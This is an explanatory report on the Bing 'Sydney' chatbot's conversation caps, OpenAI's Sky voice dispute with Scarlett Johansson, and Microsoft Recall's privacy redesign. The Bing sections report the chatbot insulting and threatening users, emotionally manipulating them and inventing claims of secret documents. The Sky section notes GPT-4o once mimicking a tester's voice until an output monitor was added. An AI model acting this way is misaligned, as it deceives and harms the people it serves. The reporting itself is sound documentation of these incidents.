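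The chatbot also stopped discussing itself, a change Microsoft did not announce. When asked about its feelings or about Sydney, it replied with some version of "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about 'feelings'* (2023) carried Bloomberg reporter Davey Alba's account of trying the chatbot. When Alba asked whether she could call it Sydney, it ended the conversation and said goodbye, according to Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You*. Microsoft's post of 17 February covered only the caps on conversation length, and the company did not answer Gizmodo's question about what had become of Sydney, so testers had to work out the rule from the refusals.

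### The users who wanted Sydney back

Many testers were angry about the limits. On Reddit they called the chatbot lobotomised and neutered, and one compared the change to cutting off a toddler's legs as it learned to walk. Some blamed Roose, and others blamed the people who had posted screenshots for attention. One user complained that refusing any question about emotions made the chatbot seem to lack empathy, and asked for a "more humanized approach". PiunikaWeb (2023) reported a #FreeSydney hashtag and a petition to bring back the original. In Laptop Mag's *Bing AI was the friend I always wanted*, a reviewer wrote that Microsoft was ruining the chatbot.

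People complained for different reasons. Some had found the chatbot entertaining. Others believed, or half believed, that it could suffer. A popular Reddit thread argued that nobody could know its pain was fake and urged people to treat it with respect. Ars Technica responded that Microsoft had needed to fix, among other things, the chatbot's ability to convince people of falsehoods through emotional manipulation. The site had received tips from readers who thought Bing had given them access to secret company documents or other people's chats, all of which the chatbot had made up.

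The practical complaint was stronger, because the five-turn limit also hindered people who were comparing products or researching a topic rather than provoking the chatbot. In its next post, *The new Bing and Edge* of 21 February, Microsoft said that many testers had asked for longer chats so that they could search more effectively, and that it intended to bring them back. It did not offer to bring back Sydney. Users and a company clashed over a chatbot's character again in 2025, when OpenAI changed GPT-4o.

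### How the caps loosened

Microsoft started raising the limits within days.

| Date, 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | no limit | no limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| by 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

From 24 February, ordinary searches no longer counted towards the daily total (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023). The session limit briefly fell from eight turns to six in early March, and Mikhail Parakhin, the head of advertising and web services, apologised for the mistake (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*). Another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, explained the next increase by saying that engineers were making "steady progress with quality of experience" (Digital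 Trends). The limit rose to 15 turns in the week that OpenAI announced GPT-4, the model behind the new Bing (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*), and then to 20 (Pureinfotech, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, 2023).

By the autumn, the cap no longer mattered to most people. When some users asked for 40 or 50 turns for research papers, Parakhin replied on 22 September, "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously". The limit had begun seven months earlier as a safety measure, but he said it now served mainly to slow down bots and to remind people to start a new chat when they changed the subject (quoted in OnMSFT, *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30*, 2023).

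In April 2024 Microsoft removed the limits on turns and daily chats for paying business customers of the assistant, by then called Copilot. The change may not have reached all of them at once. A business customer posting as Zhamatix (2024), under the heading *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*, was still hitting a cap that May. There is less evidence on ordinary users, and it is unclear whether they still faced any cap in December 2026.

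Several changes replaced the cap. The most important was probably a tagging system, invisible to users, that helped the model keep track of who had said what. gHacks reports that Microsoft added the system and raised the limits as a result. The system directly addresses one of the company's two explanations for the drift, that the model became confused in long conversations, but it does not address the other, that the model matched a user's tone.

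By early March, users could set the chatbot's tone to "Precise", for short answers focused on search, "Creative", for longer and more descriptive ones, or "Balanced", in between. Microsoft had promised these options, to give users more control, in the same post that raised the cap to six. They answered the complaint that the chatbot had become dull but offered little protection against drift, since longer answers fill the conversation record faster. The settings may not have lasted. In *How to get precise conversation style in copilot*, an undated question on a web forum, a user says many people had found them missing.

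Microsoft also loosened its restrictions on the chatbot's manner. When it introduced the tone settings, it said it had improved behaviour that "unnecessarily constrained responses" or made them seem defensive, and that users should find the chatbot more engaging. It added a counter showing how many turns were left. Bing could still be rude, though. In spring 2023 it helped a user set up a game controller and signed off with "I hope this helps, suckers", then deleted the remark and apologised, according to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat is still showing its 'rude personality' even with restrictions* (2023).

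Microsoft launched the chatbot without caps on conversation length and imposed them after complaints. The caps were hardly a commitment, since the company said when it imposed them that it would explore raising them. Four days later it promised longer chats, and it kept that promise. It never promised that the chatbot would not insult people or declare its love for them, so nobody could later hold it to that.

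### The warning from India

Scott told Roose, "These are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab." Microsoft also argued in its post of 21 February that internal testing would not typically find long and intricate sessions, and that it had released a public preview to find them. Yet Microsoft had already tested a chatbot codenamed Sydney on the public. A spokesperson confirmed that the company began testing the chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models.

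On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained about the Bing chatbot on Microsoft's support forum. The chatbot had turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what the users were talking about and asked whether this was a Bing issue.

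Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to the thread on 20 February 2023. Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those testers were posting by then. Parakhin had just tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". In the same tweet, as quoted by a reader on the AI researcher Gary Marcus's newsletter, he wrote that the team had been focusing on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI), and that the chatbot's hostility toward users was "a genuine surprise". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

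The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI, which supplied the technology, had advised Microsoft against rushing it into Bing without more training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, one of OpenAI's main concerns was that the chatbot might give inaccurate or unhinged replies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that the company had not launched the system the day he first saw it because it had to build a "safety harness" first.

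Nadella's defence has some merit, because a public test reveals behaviour that employees would not think to provoke, and no forum post could have predicted Roose's conversation with the chatbot. But Gupta's complaint described the insults and defiance three months before the launch, on a forum Microsoft ran to collect complaints. Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for not reading forum posts, but thought that after Tay they should at least have expected users to provoke the chatbot. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, and *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) now links to an archived copy of the thread.

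## OpenAI's Sky voice, 2024: consent for voices that resemble real people

The dispute over ChatGPT's Sky voice in May 2024 involved a third party, whereas most of the people Bing upset had chosen to talk to it. The actress Scarlett Johansson had turned down an offer to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and then heard OpenAI demonstrate one that she and many others thought sounded like hers.

### Voice cloning before Sky

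A *voice clone* is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Adobe gave an early demo of voice-cloning software, called VoCo, at its conference in San Diego in November 2016. A researcher, Zeyu Jin, took a recording of the comedian Keegan-Michael Key talking about kissing his dogs and his wife, and typed changes that made Key's voice say he had kissed Jordan three times. Jordan Peele, Key's comedy partner, was hosting the event. VoCo needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech. Critics worried about forged evidence and fake news recordings, though Jin had told the audience that Adobe was working on ways to detect forgeries. Adobe never released VoCo, but the criticism may not have been the reason, because the company often shows experiments at this event that go no further.

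The abuse that VoCo's critics feared came in January 2023. On 23 January the start-up ElevenLabs opened a preview of its speech software, which could clone a voice from a short sample. Within a week, users of the message board 4chan were posting fake clips of celebrities making racist remarks. In one, a voice like the actress Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. On 30 January ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse. It then restricted cloning to paying customers and promised a tool for checking whether a clip came from its software.

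Payment was a low barrier. A year later a magician used ElevenLabs to make a fake recording of President Joe Biden, which he said cost him a dollar. A political consultant sent it by robocall to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting in the primary. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, ruled that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices covered AI-generated voices.

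OpenAI was more cautious with Voice Engine, a tool that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. On 29 March 2024 it published samples but decided against a wide release. A few partners could use the tool if they had the speaker's explicit consent and told listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also proposed a "no-go voice list" to stop people creating voices too similar to those of prominent figures. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), one goal of the preview was to encourage organisations to stop using voices to verify people's identity.

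These precautions mostly dealt with copying a voice from a recording, where the obvious safeguard is to ask the speaker for consent. Sky raised a different question because OpenAI had the consent of the woman who recorded it, but Johansson complained that the voice sounded like her own.

### From casting call to pause

OpenAI began casting voices for ChatGPT a year before the dispute. On 10 May 2023 its casting agency put out a call for actors that drew more than 400 submissions in under a week, according to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). The flier asked for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices, according to a Washington Post investigation that ran in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*. The casting team shortlisted 14 actors, then narrowed the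 list, and OpenAI picked five. They recorded in San Francisco in June and July, and on 25 September 2023 their voices went into ChatGPT as Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky.

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI introduced a new model, GPT-4o, in a live-streamed demo. Staff talked to it aloud, interrupted it and had it tell a bedtime story with more and more drama, and it replied in the Sky voice. The company said paying users would start getting the new voice mode in the coming weeks. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" on X. *Her* is a 2013 film in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, voiced by Scarlett Johansson.

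In a blog post dated Sunday 19 May, six days after the demo, OpenAI announced that it was pausing Sky. On Monday it wrote on X that it was still "working to pause" the voice (Fortune, 2024). Johansson published her statement later that day. She said she had been "shocked, angered and in disbelief" on hearing the demo, and called for transparency and for laws to protect individuals.

When OpenAI paused Sky, listeners had been comparing the voice with Johansson's all week, but the public did not yet know that she had refused to work with the company. Her lawyers had already written to OpenAI twice. The pause therefore looks more like a response to a famous person's lawyers than to public anger, much of which came later. There is no sign that OpenAI had planned to remove the voice before she complained.

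### Johansson's account and OpenAI's

| | Johansson's statement | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Altman wanted to hire her to voice ChatGPT, and she declined | Altman discussed making her a sixth voice alongside the five already chosen, and she declined a week later |
| May 2024 | Altman asked her agent two days before the demo whether she would reconsider, and the demo came out before they could talk | Altman contacted her team on 10 May, three days before the demo, about becoming a future additional voice |
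| The pause | OpenAI "reluctantly agreed" after two letters from her lawyers | OpenAI paused Sky out of respect for her, after talks that began on 15 May |
| The resemblance | Close friends and news outlets could not tell the difference, and Altman's post insinuated that it was intentional | Sky is another actress's natural voice, and OpenAI never intended it to resemble Johansson's |

Both sides agree that Altman approached Johansson twice and that she never accepted. OpenAI left the first approach out of its original blog post and added it on 22 May, two days after Johansson made it public.

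The Washington Post's reporting supports OpenAI's account of the casting. Documents, recordings and interviews showed that OpenAI had hired Sky's actress months before Altman first contacted Johansson. The reporters heard brief recordings of the actress's voice test and thought her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Her agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. This evidence makes it very unlikely that OpenAI built Sky from recordings of Johansson or clips from the film, contrary to some guesses on social media.

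Whether anyone at OpenAI wanted a voice like Johansson's remains in dispute. Joanne Jang, who led work on how OpenAI's models behave, told the Post that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had made the decisions and that Altman had been travelling for much of the casting. Murati told NPR that she hadn't known what Johansson sounded like until people made the comparison. But these are recollections by executives whose company might have faced a lawsuit. NPR's report *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (Michigan Public, 2024) noted that nobody knew whether Altman had privately suggested Johansson as an inspiration.

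The casting records also cover only 2023. OpenAI wrote that the actors had since done additional work on GPT-4o's new voice capabilities, but it did not say what directions it gave them. It could have cast Sky without Johansson in mind and still directed the later performance to resemble the film *Her*.

Altman's behaviour is the strongest evidence against the company. He had called *Her* his favourite film about AI, and he told Johansson that her voice would be comforting to people. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that OpenAI would have to explain why it contacted her again just before the launch if it had never meant Sky to sound like her. Altman may simply have wanted a famous voice as well. OpenAI probably cast Sky in good faith, and Altman then encouraged the public to associate the voice with the film, although Johansson had not provided it.

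The woman who recorded Sky said through her agent that the backlash sometimes "feels personal being that it's just my natural voice", and that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson. OpenAI had promised to pay its actors for as long as it used their voices, so the pause may have cost her income. The company did not name her, citing her privacy and safety.

### Why the outcry came after the demo

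Sky had been in ChatGPT for almost eight months when OpenAI demonstrated new software behind the voice in May 2024. In the old voice mode, one program transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third program, Voice Engine, read the reply aloud. The language model received only a transcript, so it had no information about the user's tone, and the system could not laugh or sing. Replies took an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

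GPT-4o took in the user's speech and produced a spoken reply directly, in about a third of a second on average, which is close to the pace of human conversation. Willison (2024) pointed out that Voice Engine and the voice mode in the demo were different systems. People who had used Sky for months had heard it read text aloud, but in May it seemed to be performing like an actor.

Many people thought the assistant was flirting. When a presenter praised it, the assistant told him to stop because he was making it blush. Fortune (2024) reported that many people online made fun of Sky's tone, and Desi Lydic of *The Daily Show* joked that a man must have built it. OpenAI had given some thought to romance. Jang and a film director, who worked together on the chatbot's personality, had prepared an answer for users who asked it to be their girlfriend: "consider me a cheerleader not a participant".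 But that answer did not address the assistant's flirtatious manner in the rest of a conversation.

Without the film *Her*, listeners might have thought little of Sky's warm, slightly husky American voice. The demo put that voice in the same role as Johansson's character, an operating system that chats and jokes with its user, and Altman's post drew attention to the likeness. Johansson's statement then gave people a reason to object to the resemblance, because it suggested that OpenAI had asked for her voice, been refused and used a substitute.

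### The Arizona State comparison

At NPR's request, a speech laboratory at Arizona State University tested how closely Sky resembled Johansson's voice. Its researchers used several AI voice-similarity models to compare audio of Sky from OpenAI's demos with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others, but the models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as closer.

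The researchers also found that Sky's pitch was slightly higher than Johansson's, while Johansson's voice was slightly breathier. Sky was more expressive than Johansson in *Her* and far more expressive than she is in ordinary speech. The laboratory estimated the length of the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nasal passages) that would produce each voice, and the two estimates were identical. Visar Berisha, the computer scientist who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

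These results show that the likeness listeners heard was real. They are also evidence against Sky being a direct clone of Johansson's voice, since a clone would probably match her voice better than Hathaway's or Russell's. Identical vocal tract lengths prove little, because tract length depends largely on body size and many women share the same one.

Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the 600 actresses' voices, which leaves about a dozen that were at least as close. The laboratory tested Johansson because the public had already noticed the resemblance, so she was likely to rank high whether or not OpenAI had aimed for it. Acoustic measurements cannot show what the people who chose the voice intended.

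A second expert disagreed about the likeness. IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice* (2024) reported that his comparison of Sky with Johansson did not produce a match. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that they sound alike, because a test of whether two recordings come from the same speaker can fail even when listeners find the voices similar. The same article included an audio file in which Peter Marreck, a software engineer, compared Sky with a clone of Johansson's voice that he had made with ElevenLabs. Cloning her voice had become easy enough for an outsider to do it to support an argument.

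### Sound-alike singers and new laws

American courts had dealt with imitated voices long before AI, mostly in advertising. Nancy Sinatra sued the tyre company Goodyear after it licensed her hit "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" and had other singers perform it in her style. She lost on appeal in 1970. After Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford commercial, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told the singer to sound like Midler's record. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the same federal appeals court held that California law bars companies from deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

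Tom Waits, who refused on principle to make commercials, sued the snack company Frito-Lay over a radio advertisement in which another singer copied his gravelly voice. The appeals court applied the Midler rule in 1992 and upheld $2 million in punitive damages.

Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, thought Johansson might have a strong case like Midler's. In both cases the star turned the company down and then heard a voice like her own. But Ford's agency hired its singer after Midler refused, while OpenAI had cast and recorded its actress before Altman first approached Johansson. The singers in the Ford and Frito-Lay commercials also set out to imitate the stars, whereas OpenAI says its actress used her natural voice. Humphrey thought a jury would also have to decide whether people could identify Sky as Johansson. Johansson does not appear to have sued, so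 no court ever ruled on these questions.

Tennessee Governor Bill Lee signed the ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act) on 21 March 2024, less than two months before the demo. It took effect on 1 July, too late to apply to Sky. The act added voices to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses. It covers any sound readily identifiable and attributable to a particular person, whether it contains the real voice or a simulation. It also allows lawsuits against the makers of software whose main purpose is to produce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without permission. California and other states have their own rules, some of them specific to digital replicas, so a performer's rights depend partly on where the dispute arises.

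As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a federal bill, would set a national minimum by giving every person, famous or not, a property right in their voice and visual likeness. It would therefore also protect actors whose faces appear in generated video. Senators and representatives reintroduced the bill on 20 May 2026, two years after Johansson's statement. It was the fourth version in about three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). OpenAI has backed the idea since July 2024.

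The right would apply to a "digital replica", a highly realistic computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person. A living adult could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed contract with a reasonably specific description of the uses. The right would last for between ten and seventy years after the person's death. News reports, documentaries, satire and parody would be exempt, with some conditions. Platforms would have to take down unauthorised replicas after a valid complaint, and the 2026 version lets the person who posted the material contest the removal.

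It is unclear whether Sky would have broken such a law. Many listeners identified the voice as Johansson's, but it belonged to someone else. The bill as introduced would also make a company like OpenAI liable only if it knew that a replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out, and would exempt it if it then removed the replica as soon as feasible. Pausing the voice within days of hearing from Johansson's lawyers might have been enough to avoid liability.

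The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 18 June 2026 (Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The vote was unanimous, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. On 30 September Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, another Republican, blocked it. He had voted for the bill in committee but now said it raised free speech concerns, including whether it might apply to satire or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares (Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

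The bill does not appear to have moved since, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. According to S&P Global, the bill would preserve existing state laws on digital replicas, such as Tennessee's, but override future ones.

### Whether the limits lasted

OpenAI called its removal of Sky a pause and never promised to make it permanent. The new voice mode reached its first users on 30 July 2024 with the other four voices. When OpenAI extended it to paying users that September, it added five new voices and left out Sky. There is no sign that Sky has returned, so the pause has apparently lasted more than two years.

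It is harder to hold OpenAI to its broader statement that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice". The company worded it as a belief, and it covers only deliberate mimicry, not the accidental resemblance that the company said had happened with Sky.

GPT-4o had a new weakness because it produced sound directly and could in principle imitate any voice it heard. During testing it once shouted "No!" in the middle of a reply and then continued in a voice similar to the tester's. To prevent this, OpenAI trained the model to use only the preset voices and added a second program that monitors the output and stops the conversation if the voice strays from the chosen one. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in August 2024, this program caught every meaningful deviation.

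By autumn 2026 OpenAI was also letting businesses create their own voices, under terms set out in its developer instructions (OpenAI). To clone a voice from a recording, a customer needs OpenAI's approval and two recordings by the same speaker. One is a sample of up to a minute. In the other, the speaker reads a fixed sentence stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it. The request fails if the speaker departs from the script. This is much stricter than ElevenLabs' 2023 payment rule, because a clip taken from a film or an interview would not contain the sentence.

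OpenAI has looser rules for voices that customers create by describing them. Any customer using its developer service can type a description of the accent, apparent age, pitch and texture they want. They need no consent recording because there is no speaker to ask. OpenAI prohibits requests to imitate a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, which would rule out asking for the voice in *Her*. But a customer could ask for the smooth, husky voice of an American woman in her thirties, without naming anyone, and get one that many listeners take for Johansson's. OpenAI warns customers that voices made this way may not be unique, and its instructions don't mention a check for resemblance to famous people, such as the one it proposed in March 2024.

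## Microsoft Recall, 2024: from on by default to off by default

On 20 May 2024, the day Johansson published her statement about Sky, Microsoft launched a new class of laptops called Copilot+ PCs. Their chip runs AI models on the machine itself, which made possible features such as Recall. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and lets the owner search the pictures. Yusuf Mehdi, who had helped launch the new Bing a year earlier, told the audience it would be "as if you have photographic memory", according to the transcript of *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* (Nadella and Mehdi, 2024).

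Carolina Hernandez, whose team built Recall, gave the demo. She had spent weeks looking for a dress for her grandmother to wear to a wedding. A search for "blue dress" brought up the dresses she had seen on shopping sites, and a longer description found the family's Discord chat about a sequined pantsuit. She then scrolled back to a snapshot of a Teams meeting and copied a line that a colleague had shared. Nobody on stage mentioned that the chat and the meeting included messages and remarks from other people.

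Mehdi described Microsoft's approach as "very conservative". The company would keep the data on the device and would not train AI models on it, and users could delete anything Recall had captured. Pavan Davuluri, who led the Windows engineering team, added that users could pause Recall or exclude particular apps and websites. Users could do these things only if they knew Recall was running, but none of the speakers said while presenting it whether it would be on when a buyer first started the laptop. It would be on unless the buyer turned it off during setup.

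### What the preview build stored

Recall used optical character recognition to extract the text from each screenshot and saved it to a database file in the user's own folder. It also converted images and text into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together for items with similar meanings, so a search could connect "peacock" with blue clothes. Willison noted that a Microsoft engineer had confirmed this and that Recall did not seem to use a large language model.

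Outsiders could check the design before the laptops went on sale because a preview version of Windows already contained Recall's code. A developer known as Albacore published a tool that switched Recall on. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, got it working on a computer without the special chip. He published his findings in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, which Willison (2024) linked to on 1 June.

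The database was in plain text. Beaumont wrote that programs could read it without administrator rights and that he could open it from another user's account on the same computer. Several days of his work took up about 90 kilobytes. If "several" means five, three months of text would take up about 1.6 megabytes, which a thief could copy in seconds.

Beaumont then attacked his own machine with an off-the-shelf infostealer, a common type of malware that collects saved passwords. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to act, by which time the infostealer had taken the Recall data. He withheld the technical details to give Microsoft time to respond.

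Beaumont also found that messages stayed in Recall's database after a user deleted them or an app deleted them automatically. Recall skipped private windows in Microsoft's Edge browser but not in Google Chrome. Beaumont quoted a warning on Microsoft's help page that Recall "will not hide information such as passwords or financial account numbers".

Ars Technica ran Recall on its own test machine for *Windows Recall demands an extraordinary level of trust that Microsoft hasn't earned* (2024) and confirmed how easily someone with access to a PC could find and read Recall's data. The researcher Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall, a free tool that extracted the data. He said the work involved "no rocket science", according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Flips Off AI Recall After Alarming Privacy Backlash Concerns*.

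According to Beaumont, Microsoft had told the BBC that hackers could not access the data remotely, which he said was wrong. Recall did store everything locally, as the company said, but that mainly protects users from Microsoft. Malware running on the laptop can still read the data. Disk encryption protects a stolen laptop that is switched off, but it doesn't stop malware, because Windows decrypts files for any software the logged-in user is running.

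Beaumont also thought many people would never want a searchable record of their private lives, and privacy specialists had told him they were extremely worried about Recall in homes with domestic abuse. He called it "wordsmithing" for Microsoft to describe Recall as optional when users had to turn it off. He advised the company to "recall Recall," rework it, and release it later.

### Five steps in 340 days

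| Date | Days after the demo | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2024 | 18 | Said Recall would be off by default and added identity checks and encryption |
| 13 June 2024 | 24 | Removed it from the launch of the laptops on 18 June |
| 27 September 2024 | 130 | Published a redesigned security architecture |
| 22 November 2024 | 186 | Gave the new version to volunteer testers |
| 25 April 2025 | 340 | Began the general release, with the EU to follow later |

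The 7 June changes came within about a week of Beaumont's post. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft wrote that it had heard "a clear signal" from customers. Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on during setup. Users would have to enrol in Windows Hello, the sign-in system that checks a face, fingerprint or PIN, and pass a check before viewing their history. Windows would decrypt snapshots only after that check.

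Microsoft did not name Beaumont or say he was right, but it wrote that "we encrypted the search index database", which would be an improvement only if the database had lacked that protection. In the same post, it said that encryption stopped even administrators from viewing other users' snapshots. Beaumont had said he could read another user's database, so either he and Microsoft were describing different files or versions, or one of them was wrong.

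Six days later, and five days before the laptops went on sale, Microsoft removed Recall from the launch. Members of the Windows Insider Program, who test early versions of Windows, were to get it "in the coming weeks", but they waited more than five months. Briel's *Microsoft postpones the test of Windows 11 feature "Recall" again* reported that the company had moved the test from October to December. The first testers got it slightly sooner, as Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) announced. The general release began with an optional Windows update, and heise online's *Microsoft* noted that users in the EU would have to wait.

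There is little sign that Microsoft had planned these changes before the demo. Its launch post, *Introducing Copilot+ PCs*, describes Recall as a preview, but an editor's note shows that the company added this after publication. On 3 May, Microsoft had publicly made security its top priority, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another goal. That instruction, which Beaumont quoted back at the company, may help explain why Microsoft withdrew a headline feature from a launch only days away.

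### How the redesign works

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes a much more elaborate system. Its main component is an enclave, a section of memory that the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, isolates so that even the core of Windows and an administrator's programs cannot read it. Recall encrypts each snapshot with a separate key, and also encrypts the vectors because they can reveal private information. A security chip in the laptop protects the keys and ties them to the user's Windows Hello identity.

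Before a user can search, Windows Hello checks their identity. The enclave then briefly decrypts the data, runs the search and passes the results to the Recall app for display. The permission expires after a while, and limits on repeated requests slow down any program that tries to read everything at once. David Weston, Microsoft's vice president for operating system security, told Windows Central (2024), "Anything sensitive is always encrypted".

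Microsoft also let users remove Recall from Windows. It turned on a filter meant to keep out passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers. Microsoft had warned on its help page that Recall would not hide this kind of information. An internal team spent months trying to break the design, and the company hired an outside security firm to do the same. Such reviews are ordinary for software that handles sensitive data, but Microsoft mentioned none when it presented Recall in May.

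Recall took more engineering to fix than Duplex, where Google could keep its promise that the system would identify itself by adding a sentence to each call. Anyone with a suitable PC could test whether a program could read the Recall database, and no statement from Microsoft could have changed the result. This made the criticism hard to dismiss and explains why the fix took so long. Microsoft announced that Recall would be off by default 18 days after unveiling it, but took 340 days to release a version it was willing to defend.

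Turning Recall off by default was easier than building the secure enclave, but it probably protects more people, because most users keep the default settings and a laptop with Recall off has no Recall history to steal. Microsoft chose the wrong default at first, as OpenAI later did for film and television characters in its Sora 2 video generator.

### Hagenah's second tool

The filter for sensitive information was the first part of the redesign to draw complaints. TechRadar ran a headline saying that the filter for credit card details "doesn't work". Microsoft had claimed only that the filter "helps reduce" how much sensitive information Recall stores, so it could miss some card numbers without contradicting that claim.

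A more serious finding came in 2026, when Hagenah published TotalRecall Reloaded. The tool targets the Recall app, which has to receive decrypted snapshots to show them. It does not break the encryption, and Hagenah called the enclave "rock solid". iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* explains that the app runs outside the enclave, without the sandbox or code checks that would stop another program from inserting its own code. Hagenah's tool inserts its code without administrator rights, waits until the user opens Recall and passes the Windows Hello check, then requests the screenshots and text through the same channels as the app.

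He found that the tool could fetch the most recent snapshots, read some information about the database and delete the whole history without a Windows Hello check, according to Windows Central's *Why this Windows Recall feature raises real security questions*.

Hagenah reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. On 3 April the company closed the case, concluding that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". Weston thanked him for reporting it but said that the access he demonstrated did "not represent a bypass of a security boundary". PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* reported that Weston pointed to the time limit and the restrictions on repeated requests.

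The documentation partly supports Microsoft. Its 2024 post stated that the Recall app ran outside the enclave, that the design treated the app as untrusted, and that the system had to release whatever the user asked for. But the post also claimed that only information the user requested while using Recall would leave the enclave, and Hagenah's tool requests information the user never asked for. Microsoft had also written that the time limit restricted malware trying to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, which is how the tool works. Windows Central added that data sent to the app can persist long after the user has stopped using Recall, which would make a time limit less useful.

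It is also unclear how hard a fix would be. The student newspaper RubicOnline argued that Microsoft would have to overhaul Windows, because screen recorders and anti-cheat software need access to other programs. But Microsoft already runs one part of Recall, the service that saves snapshots, as a protected process, which Windows shields from ordinary programs. Microsoft might be able to extend some protection to the app that displays the snapshots without changing the rules for all software.

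The redesign still made theft considerably harder. In the 2024 preview, malicious software could copy a readable file with the whole history at any time. To get the full history in 2026, it had to be running in the account of someone who had turned Recall on and wait for that person to open Recall. Infostealers, the threat Beaumont tested, run in the user's account, so the danger he described remains in a narrower form.

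### Apps that block Recall

In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall from capturing its windows (Schneier, 2025, *Signal Blocks Windows Recall*). Signal marks its window as copy-protected, as video services do with films, and Recall does not save protected content. The web browser Brave also blocks Recall, according to RubicOnline.

Signal's block protects the friends and colleagues whose messages appear on a Recall user's screen, a group Microsoft's changes left out. The user agrees to be recorded, but they do not, and they have no way of knowing it is happening. A message set to disappear after a day could still be stored on the user's laptop months later. Microsoft lets the user exclude an app, but this protects the sender only if the user thinks to do it. The redesign also does little about domestic abuse, because Recall accepts a PIN as a fallback and an abusive partner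 may know it.

### Recall in December 2026

Recall is still opt-in. Microsoft wrote in its September 2024 post that Recall "is always opt-in", and its support page, *Retrace your steps with Recall*, tells users they need to opt in before Recall saves snapshots. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft's Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul* described it as off by default in April 2026, and Voss found the same a month later in *The Screenshot Diary*. Nothing since then suggests that Microsoft has changed the default. The commitment has lasted two and a half years, including 19 months in which customers could use the product.

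Workplaces have a stricter rule. Beaumont had found that Recall was on by default for companies too, so administrators would have had to turn it off. Under Microsoft's later policy, quoted by the security firm Assured, Recall is off on all commercial devices, and staff can opt in only if their employer allows it. Microsoft's June 2024 post also said that employers could not turn on snapshots for their employees.

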